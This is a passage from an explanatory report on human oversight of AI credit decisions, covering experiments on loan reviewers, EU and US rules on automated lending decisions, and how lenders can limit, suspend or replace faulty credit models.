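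Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the simpler signal closed 40% of the gap between the group given the exact score and a reviewer who made perfect use of it, leaving a gap of about six points. The participants had no useful information beyond the AI's, so a perfect reviewer would have followed the signal, and a lender in this position would do better without reviewers. If a reviewer does know something extra, hiding the exact score could be harmful, because she needs to know how close the case is to judge whether her information should change the result.

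The 50% threshold also suits only this experiment, where both kinds of error count equally. The toy lender would need a threshold of a 13.3% default rate.

### Missing facts and complicated files

People did worse than an algorithm when they decided on their own. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The default figure is relative, so if 10% of the loans that people underwrote had defaulted, the algorithm's rate would have been about 9.3%. The 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues reports a sample of 140,000 applications and higher interest rates on the algorithm's loans, so part of the extra profit may have come from charging borrowers more.

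People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as the loans became riskier and more complex. Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the lender gave its underwriters guidelines that simplified the many risk factors, so people worked with less detail than the algorithm did. The experiment compared people with the algorithm, so it doesn't show what people would have added by reviewing the algorithm's decisions.

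This appears to contradict HIIG, which concluded from its case study that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. But a case can be ambiguous either because the file contains dozens of interacting facts, which a model is better at weighing, or because it lacks the fact that matters, as with the parents on parental leave, and someone has to ask for it. HIIG also based its conclusion on what people in the industry reported and had no repayment records to test it against.

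An experiment with suppliers supports this distinction. Suppliers often deliver goods and let the customer pay later, which makes them lenders. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores business customers and recommends a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommended limit and told them to use it to account for private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

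Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with accounts, the suppliers with the slider did no better than the others, perhaps because the model already had enough data.

The experiment compares more discretion with less, because the other suppliers did not simply follow the model's recommendation. Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers gave already differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. Some suppliers' staff had to follow it strictly, while others could depart from it, sometimes only with a senior manager's approval. The slider changed the credit report itself, so staff could use their judgement and still have the paperwork they needed. The main measure was mild, since it counted payments up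 to 30 days overdue as late, and two months is too short to see most serious losses. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

More information can help reviewers even when it comes from the lender's own files. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led evaluators to rethink their first judgements and notice overlooked connections in the data. It also reduced gender bias.

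### Officers with the last word

At a company in Zhejiang province, China, that lends to small businesses, loan officers made lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers to work with the AI, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%. In the toy pricing example, such a cap lowers the highest acceptable probability of default from 20.6% to 12.9%. The lender then has to reject more applicants or find out which of them are safer than they look.

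The AI now recommends whether to approve each application, and at what amount, interest rate and term. A randomly assigned officer then meets the applicant online and makes the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI, rather than comparing the company's three phases.

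| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned 8.6% more on average, but they earned less than the AI's terms on about 43% of the loans.

The average gain is weaker evidence for the officers than it looks. It came mainly from lending larger amounts, since the officers set credit limits 27% higher. The calculation also leaves out the officers' salaries. More importantly, it assumes that borrowers would have repaid equally well if the company had followed the AI. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent that money to other people at the average interest rate, with the same repayment record. The calculation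 therefore leaves out any losses the AI would have prevented by refusing bad borrowers.

The company recovered almost all of the money it lent, so the study could not test whether officers picked safer borrowers. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may pressure borrowers through their relatives and business associates. A lender that could not collect debts this way might have lost money on the same overrides.

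According to the company, the officers rarely refused loans that the AI had approved, so they mostly approved applicants it had rejected and changed the terms for others. A reviewer with this job, like the employee at the Luxembourg bank, can reduce wrongful refusals but can't stop a bad loan that the model has approved. Credit2B's suppliers could both raise and lower limits, and they made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases.

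Züger and colleagues propose "special case handling" as a separate role for people in automated lending. The parental-leave case, where someone took a file out of the normal process, fits this role. Handling such cases may be a better use of reviewers' time than a second look at every file, but a lender would still have to recognise them.

### What reviewers stand to gain

Chen and colleagues also looked at when officers added value and when they destroyed it. The table gives some of their results in percentage points of the amount lent. On average, officers added 0.2 points.

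| Circumstance | Difference from other loans |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.2 |
| Officer had fallen behind colleagues in approvals | −0.7 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.0 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |

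The first two rows support the case for soft information. The effects of hometown ties and of falling behind are each larger than the benefit from soft information, and they suggest that officers sometimes served their own interests or their friends'. The company encouraged rivalry among officers by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

The researchers interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, because officers should know that the AI is better at complicated cases. But even an officer who trusts the AI may misjudge a borrower with several debts because the case is hard. Jansen and colleagues' underwriters also misjudged hard cases, although they had no recommendation that they could reject.

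In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers with equal weight on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months. In the second half of the year, notes about family support and business prospects added more to profits, and hometown ties no longer had a statistically significant effect. But officers who had fallen behind did more damage than before, as did decisions on borrowers with other loans, and tiredness began to show in the results. The company separated its sales and loan departments around the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

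Competition can also distort a reviewer's judgement. American car dealers usually send an application to several lenders, and an underwriter who wants to win the business can offer too low a rate. According to *Rise of the Machines*, the gap between people and the algorithm was widest at cut-offs where such conflicts of interest were likely.

Similarly, when several of Credit2B's suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on customers who then paid worse. They may have done so deliberately, because a supplier also earns money on the goods it sells. Orders grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider. That is a surprisingly large effect for two months, and Costello and colleagues could not link the orders to particular customers. Such a decision would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payment, even if it made money.

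### Do reviewers stop a biased model?

Lenders and lawmakers also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers do so, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

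The "borrowers" were members of the public. Each had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to send back. Each banker saw 12 pairs of borrowers and chose one from each pair. The researchers paid the banker whatever one of the chosen borrowers had returned. The hiring version used an arithmetic task instead of a loan.

Some participants chose without help. Others got advice from a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them which model they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

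Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias by nationality. Before the task, German and Italian participants had tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Participants could therefore undo a model's fairness by overriding it.

This is weak evidence of automation bias. In another summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, while EU Policy Lab (2024), which publicises the Commission's research, wrote that participants "largely ignored" it. Both can be true, because someone choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the advice half the time. Notably, a warning about discrimination did not make people follow a model less.

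Money may explain part of this. In the researchers' checks, the generic lending model classified 91.7% of borrowers correctly, compared with 84.5% for the fair one, so a banker who cared only about repayment had no reason to avoid the generic model. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers who know only what is in the file, but it did not test reviewers who could investigate a case or whose employer rewarded them for fair decisions.

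### Reviewers in a crisis

None of these experiments was designed to test reviewers during an economic shock. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, comes closest, comparing American car loans approved by software with those approved by people, before and after the start of the pandemic. The people in her study judged applications that the software had referred to them, without seeing everything behind its assessment, so her results are more about human judgement in general than about correcting recommendations.

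Lenders send different kinds of borrowers to software and to human reviewers, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Khoei instead compared borrowers just above and just below the credit scores at which automated approval suddenly becomes more common, because these borrowers are much alike. The cut-offs were 720 at Nissan's finance company and 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's. Her sample contains almost 180,000 loans from 2018 to 2022.

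Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. These differences are very large compared with the default rates for the whole sample, which were 0.3%, 1.4% and 2.7%.

The estimates apply only to the few borrowers for whom the cut-off determined whether the decision was automated. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 5.5 percentage points. The estimate of 14.3 points is therefore the difference between all loans on the two sides, roughly 0.8 points, divided by 0.055. This division also magnifies any unrelated difference between the two sides, so an unrelated difference of 0.2 points would change the estimate by about 3.6 points.

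The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Khoei also found that lenders that automated every decision did worse in the pandemic than those that also used human reviewers, mainly with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores. This comparison does not depend on the cut-offs, though the lenders may have differed in other ways.

Khoei argues that underwriters responded to the crisis by lending smaller amounts for shorter periods and asking for larger down payments. They could also discount credit scores that forbearance had inflated and consider layoffs in an applicant's industry. A manager could have applied some of these changes to the automated loans too, by lowering the maximum loan for everyone. The automated loans also became relatively more expensive, which may itself have caused some defaults.

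During the pandemic, lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved only slightly more applications to human underwriters. Those underwriters were already busy, and hiring was slow. Human review is therefore hard to expand just when a model becomes unreliable.

Results from ordinary times can't show how well reviewers would cope with an economic shock. A good model's mistakes are normally scattered, so a reviewer can look for the few files that seem wrong. In a shock, the model may be wrong about hundreds of similar applicants at once. If it makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 files and a reviewer has time to examine 50 files, she can correct at most 50 mistakes. She would help more by reporting the pattern to whoever sets the cut-offs.

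The experiments did not include an attacker either. If the software approves an altered record, reviewers may never see it, as in the Luxembourg test, and if they do, the figures may look normal. A conversation with the applicant could expose an invented borrower, but it also gives a fraudster a chance to be persuasive. The most valuable notes that Chinese loan officers made were about relatives who would help the borrower, and a dishonest applicant can promise such help as easily as an honest one.

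## When does the law give a person the last word on a loan?

European law often entitles a refused applicant to have a person look at her case, whether or not reviewers make good decisions. American federal law mainly entitles her to know why the lender refused her, and neither body of law gives her a right to the loan.

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

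A lender can still automate its decisions in three situations:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The applicant has explicitly consented.

In the first and third situations, the lender must at least let her get human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. So the software can refuse her first, and a person has to look at the case only if she asks.

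Whether a lender can use the contract exception in Article 22 depends on how "necessary" is read. A strict reading would exclude any lender that could hire people to decide, while a looser one would clearly cover a company with Affirm's 255 transactions a minute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a lender could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal was part of one of two linked packages that the Commission presented that month, according to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide. The other package became law in July 2026, but the three regulations it amends, listed in its title in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), do not include the GDPR. Article 22 will keep its current wording unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the separate proposal.

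### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates credit scores and supplies them to banks. She asked the company what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

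If SCHUFA was right about that, OQ could not force anyone to explain the score. SCHUFA would not have to, because the bank had made the decision, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), its first ruling on Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term, that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and that the score affected OQ significantly. On the last point, it relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low.

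SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions for such scores, even if nobody complains, because the CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition, not just a right that people must invoke. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a section of Germany's data protection law authorises the scoring. They had serious doubts, because that section regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

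The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and the refusal rate is a poor guide to how strongly a bank relies on a score. Suppose 100 people have low scores and 95 of them really are bad risks. A clerk who always follows the score refuses all 100, while a perfect reviewer refuses 95, so the two rates are nearly the same. The legal status of SCHUFA's score also depends on how much weight a bank gives it, which SCHUFA can't control.

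Züger and colleagues take the judgment to mean that a process is still automated if an employee merely accepts the software's recommendation. That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but it goes further than the ruling. The Court found that the agency's score was itself the decision, and did not rule on what a bank employee has to do. It was also worried about a gap that arises when three parties are involved, but only two are involved when a German bank's own software shows a clerk a red light.

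This argument mostly doesn't arise under a newer EU law, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. It lets a consumer ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment isn't solely automated. She can then get an explanation, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, so the parents on parental leave would still depend on Article 22 or on a helpful caseworker.

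### What the lender has to explain

The right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing the reasons for it. The Court dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

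Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also gave her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which could not explain why she had failed a credit assessment for a payment of €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data produce the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

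The CJEU agreed that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

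In the invented scorecard, an applicant with a missed payment and less than five years in her job has a predicted default rate of 10%. If the limit is 8%, the lender could tell her that she would have passed without the missed payment (4.7%) or with five years in the job (6.3%). She can act on that, and it reveals much less than the full formula. But such an explanation is harder to produce for a model with 2,500 variables, many of which change together, and the lender has to choose which of many possible changes to mention. The Court made clear that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

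Trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from giving an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant can see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

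These rights are slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the CJEU gave its answer more than five years later, and the case then went back to Vienna. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and also waited more than five years. A judgment in five years doesn't help an applicant who needs a car to start a job next month, though it may help later applicants.

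### What the AI Act adds

While the GDPR gives rights to applicants, the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores as high-risk, which means special rules on design, oversight and security apply to them. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes scores for consumer loans and mortgages, and scores that an agency passes to somebody else, as SCHUFA does.

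The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, this exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. If a fraud model mistakes a young woman with a short credit history for a synthetic identity, she loses the loan just as she would with a bad credit score, but the high-risk rules don't apply to that model. She may still have rights under Article 22, which has no general exception for fraud checks.

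The Commission also places some surprising systems outside the class. One is software that handles complaints about loan decisions, provided it doesn't assess creditworthiness itself. Another is an assistant that helps people fill in the application and shows how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. Such an assistant could work much like the sliders in Nairobi.

The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. Many of the German banks' traffic lights work this way. A bank could therefore use an if-then rule to refuse someone a loan without having to follow the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple logistic-regression scorecard.

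For systems that are high-risk, Article 14 concerns human oversight. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
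- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure

Nothing in this list requires a person to review every loan. Upstart's former chief executive could keep his rule of not overruling the model, as long as the people responsible for oversight were able to overrule it. Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm an identification made by some biometric systems before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for refusing a loan.

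The duty concerning automation bias is also weak. Someone can know about the bias and still accept every recommendation, especially if she has two minutes for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and it discusses how hard the duty is to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the lender sets the reviewer's workload and bonus. Article 26 requires lenders to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes closer to the conditions that made overrides useful in the experiments.

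Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must take suitable measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, among other attacks. A test like the constrained search at the Luxembourg bank would help a provider show that it has done so. But a lender could pass every such test and still approve the woman who moved her card debt to her brother, because nobody has tampered with the model or the file.

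Providers must also state their system's accuracy and how they measured it. If they report only the AUC, which measures ranking, a buyer should ask for a measure of calibration too.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For systems that control access to essential services, including credit, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then can benefit from a grace period until their design changes significantly. An old scorecard that is left unchanged might therefore remain outside the rules for years. Whether routine retraining counts as a significant change will matter a great deal to lenders that update their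 models every few months.

### American lenders owe reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons it relied on. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

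For the applicant with the invented scorecard, the notice might list a recent missed payment and a short time in her job. Unlike the explanation the CJEU suggested, it doesn't have to show whether she would have got the loan if either one had been different.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, which the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days. That is much faster than the lawsuits of OQ and CK, and it may be the more useful right for someone whose file contains another person's debt. But if she did miss the payment, the record is correct and she has nothing to dispute, even if she had a good reason. Neither law requires anyone at the lender to listen to her explanation.

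Colorado tried to go further with its 2024 law on high-risk AI (SB 24-205), which included a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible, and a right to correct wrong data. The law treated a bank as compliant if the bank's supervisors already applied equivalent rules. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026 amid efforts to rewrite the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect what lenders in Colorado have to do now.

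### One refused applicant

An adviser at a German bank told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment because he was about to retire. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment was easily enough to last until then. The rating system could not record this, so it counted him as having no income.

Suppose an applicant received €30,000, spends €2,200 a month and wants a loan with repayments of €300 a month. His pension of €2,600 a month starts in ten months. He needs €25,000 until then, so he will have €5,000 left when it starts. The software refuses him, and he asks for a human review. If the reviewer sees only the form, which shows an income of zero, she will probably refuse him again.

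The reviewer first has to be able to see that the missing income caused the refusal. She also needs the applicant's severance agreement and pension statement, which won't be in the file unless someone asks for them. A banking expert complained to the researchers that online applications often have no free-text field. The applicant's right to express his point of view is therefore a practical necessity, because the reviewer has no other way to learn what the form left out.

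She then must be able to approve the loan. If the software lets her change only the data, she might enter the severance payment as a salary of €3,000 a month. He would get his loan, but the lender would later train its model on a false salary. It is better to let her override the result and record why.

Formal authority to overrule a recommendation may still not give a reviewer the last word in practice. Züger and colleagues list several factors that influence whether employees depart from a recommendation, including their bonuses and whether they fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision. Because only bad approvals come to light, a reviewer can protect herself by accepting a recommended refusal.

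Human review is harder if the man is turned down because of a low score from a credit agency. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score may itself be the decision, in which case his right to human intervention applies to the agency. An employee there can correct his data, but only the bank's reviewer can approve the loan, and she can't see how the agency calculated the score. For the review to work, she must be free to approve him despite the score, or the agency must explain it well enough for her to judge whether the severance payment resolves the problem.

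Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* reproduces, requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. As with "draws strongly", an outsider would struggle to use this factor to tell a real review from a signature, because a reviewer may rely on a good score and still be paying attention. A lender could get better evidence by planting errors in the files. If 20 of 200 files contain a debt that the attached documents clearly disprove, a reviewer who corrects none of them isn't reviewing the files.

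Even a careful reviewer can't correct a mistake that isn't in the file. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant only because an index like Upstart's was mistakenly set too high, even though every figure in her file is correct. In the US, the lender's notice might still list her missed payment as a reason, since she would have been approved without it, even though people with the same record got loans a few months earlier. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result would also miss the cause, because the index isn't personal data. Even if she won her appeal, the index would still be wrong for other applicants.

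## How can a lending system be limited, stopped or replaced?

An appeal corrects one refusal, but an error that affects thousands of applicants requires a change to the system. The lender can restrict what the model may do, replace it with another version or, most drastically, switch the system off.

### Measures short of a shutdown

Suppose early payments suggest that every default rate has risen by half, as in the toy recession, but there are too few payments to be sure. The lender could lend less until it knows more. An applicant with a predicted default rate of 10% brings an expected profit of 25 if rates have not risen and an expected loss of 12.5 if they have, so refusing her is better only if the probability of a rise is above two-thirds. For an applicant with a predicted rate of 12%, the expected profit is 10 and the expected loss is 35, so refusing her is better once that probability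 is above about 22%. A lender that is unsure should therefore turn away its riskiest applicants first rather than cut all lending by the same proportion.

Smaller loans also limit the loss, and the lender keeps receiving repayment data. Raising the price of loans works less well, because safe borrowers can often find a cheaper loan elsewhere.

A lender can send some applications to a human reviewer instead of the system, such as those from applicants in an industry that has just shut down. This works only while there are few such applications.

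A lender can have a second model score the same applications as the current one without letting it decide any of them. The lender can see where the two models disagree before any loans are repaid, and use those disagreements to choose which applicants to examine. But if both models learned from the same past loans, they may make the same mistake, and the comparison won't reveal it. The lender also can't find out whether the second model was right about people the current model refused, because they received no loan to repay.

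Returning to an earlier version helps when the latest update caused the fault, for example because the lender retrained the model on distorted records like those of 2020–21. But if the economy has changed, an older version will usually be even more out of date. The lender must also have kept the earlier version working, along with the data feeds it needs.

A kill switch is a way, set up in advance, to suspend the system immediately. A person can operate it, or a circuit breaker can halt the system automatically when some measure passes a preset limit. If a lender approves about 200 loans an hour, the number will usually vary by chance between about 170 and 230. A breaker set at 300 would catch a software fault that approves every applicant, but not a model that approves 10% too many loans. A breaker that counted applications could also trip when the system has no fault, for instance during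 a surge like that of March 2020.

The table shows one workable way to organise these decisions, though the law does not require it. Monitoring applicants and repayments can supply most of the triggers.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Applications in progress | Loans already made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit volume, size or price | Early payments worse than predicted | Head of credit policy | New limits apply to people without an offer | Terms stay the same |
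| Refer unusual cases | Records unlike the training data, or signs of fraud | Risk manager sets the rule, reviewers decide the cases | Referred cases wait | Reviewers check similar recent loans |
| Run a rival model | Doubts about the ranking | Independent model validators | Current model still decides | Repayments help to compare the models |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors after an update | Model's owner and the validators | Earlier version scores them again | Lender looks for people it overcharged |
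| Suspend the model | Errors that narrower limits can't contain | Designated risk officer | They wait or go to the fallback | Payment collection continues |
| Start the fallback | Suspension or a vendor's failure | Same officer, following an approved plan | Fallback assesses them afresh | Terms stay the same |

A shutdown plan needs rules for applications in progress. An applicant who has only filled in the form can wait for the fallback, but one who already holds an offer may have turned down another lender because of it. Whether the lender can withdraw that offer depends on the contract and the law. In the United States, the 30-day deadline for answering a complete application also keeps running during a shutdown.

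Loans already made mostly stay as they are, however bad the model was. The lender can refund a borrower it overcharged, but it can't demand early repayment just because it should have refused the loan.

The officer who can suspend the model shouldn't earn a bonus that depends on loan volume. A lender could also let one person stop the model but require two to restart it, because the pressure to resume lending will grow every day the model is stopped.

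### Can people take over?

Upstart received more than two million applications in the third quarter of 2025. There is no measured figure for how long a person would need to review each one, but at 20 minutes each, two million would take about 667,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 520 hours in a quarter, so Upstart would need about 1,280 reviewers. If each review took half an hour, which is how long loan officers at the company in Zhejiang spend with each applicant, Upstart would need more than 1,900.

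Simple entry rules that refused 60% of applicants before anyone opened a file would cut the number of reviewers needed to about 510. But a lender is unlikely to keep 510 trained people in reserve in case its model fails, and Khoei's study of car loans found that hiring was slow when the pandemic began.

Even a short shutdown creates a large backlog. Two million applications a quarter is about 22,000 a day. If each review takes 20 minutes, 50 reviewers can handle 1,200 applications in a working day, so they would need about 18 working days to clear one day's applications. A two-day backlog would take them about 37 working days, well past the 30-day deadline.

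Human oversight is expensive even when nothing has failed. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The share in lending may be quite different.

A more realistic fallback is a simple scorecard with strict limits, which leaves reviewers only the borderline cases. It will probably rank borrowers less accurately than the model it replaces, and it helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. In a recession, an old scorecard will also predict too few defaults, and if a data supplier sends the wrong incomes, both models will use them. A lender can prepare by letting the scorecard decide a small share of ordinary applications, which shows whether it works and provides repayment records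 to calibrate it.

### When stopping does the damage

Stopping a lending system can cut off credit just when people need it most, as small businesses found in March 2020. A restaurant that has lost its customers may need a loan to pay this month's wages, and an approval three months later could come too late. Because the owner may lose her business while the lender forgoes only a small profit, a lender that considers only its own losses will tend to stop too soon.

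Lending with a broken model can hurt borrowers too. A loan the restaurant can't repay adds to the owner's debts and damages her credit record, and heavy losses may leave the lender unable to lend to anyone else.

A complete stop also ends the supply of new repayment records, which makes it harder to know when to restart. The lender could instead make 500 loans to applicants with a predicted default rate of 10%. About 50 will default if the prediction is right, and about 75 if the true rate is 15%. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart, but the lender has to wait for the outcomes. If the true rate is 15%, the test costs 6,250 on average.

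### The American guidance of April 2026

US bank supervisors deal with faulty models through model risk management, a lender's procedures for testing, approving, monitoring and correcting its models. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

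The new guidance is not binding, and it states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore act if a bank's neglect of a faulty model makes its lending unsafe.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also find it relevant if they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. A local bank that makes most of its loans through a rented machine-learning model could fit that description.

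For a model that no longer performs as expected, the guidance lists recalibration, redevelopment and overlays (adjustments to the model's output). In the toy recession, multiplying every prediction by 1.5 would be an overlay. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. The guidance has no section on suspending a model or what should replace it.

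The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI that is neither generative (producing text or other content) nor agentic (carrying out tasks with some independence). It therefore covers a gradient-boosted credit score but not an AI agent that handles a loan application. It also excludes fixed if-then rules with no statistical theory behind them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

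In April the OCC said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June CNA still described the request as planned, and it is unclear whether it has appeared since.

### What examiners ask since November

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, gave examiners a framework for the kinds of AI that the April guidance had left out. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so a system doesn't have to surpass human ability to count. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) groups 16 components under six pillars:

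- Purpose covers what the system is allowed to do.
- Risk covers the consequences if an output or action is wrong.
- Control covers the safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- Oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience covers how the bank contains and repairs failures while critical services continue.
- Assurance covers the evidence that the controls still work.

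The framework also sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 is for uses that have significant autonomy and can affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC gives "real-time credit decisioning" as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of Tier 2. The factors that determine a use's tier include how serious and how reversible a decision is, and whether the bank can explain it well enough to give a refused applicant the reasons. The tiers are illustrative, and none has a fixed set of controls.

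What this means for the credit models at Upstart or Affirm depends on whether they are generative or agentic. The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses it has in mind, but a footnote applies the April principles to models that are neither. A bank's gradient-boosted score would therefore fall mainly under the April guidance, even if it decides on loans in real time. If an AI agent collects the documents, requests the score and sends the offer, the November framework fits the agent better. The November framework also has the more detailed advice on stopping a system, though it is less concerned with conventional credit scores.

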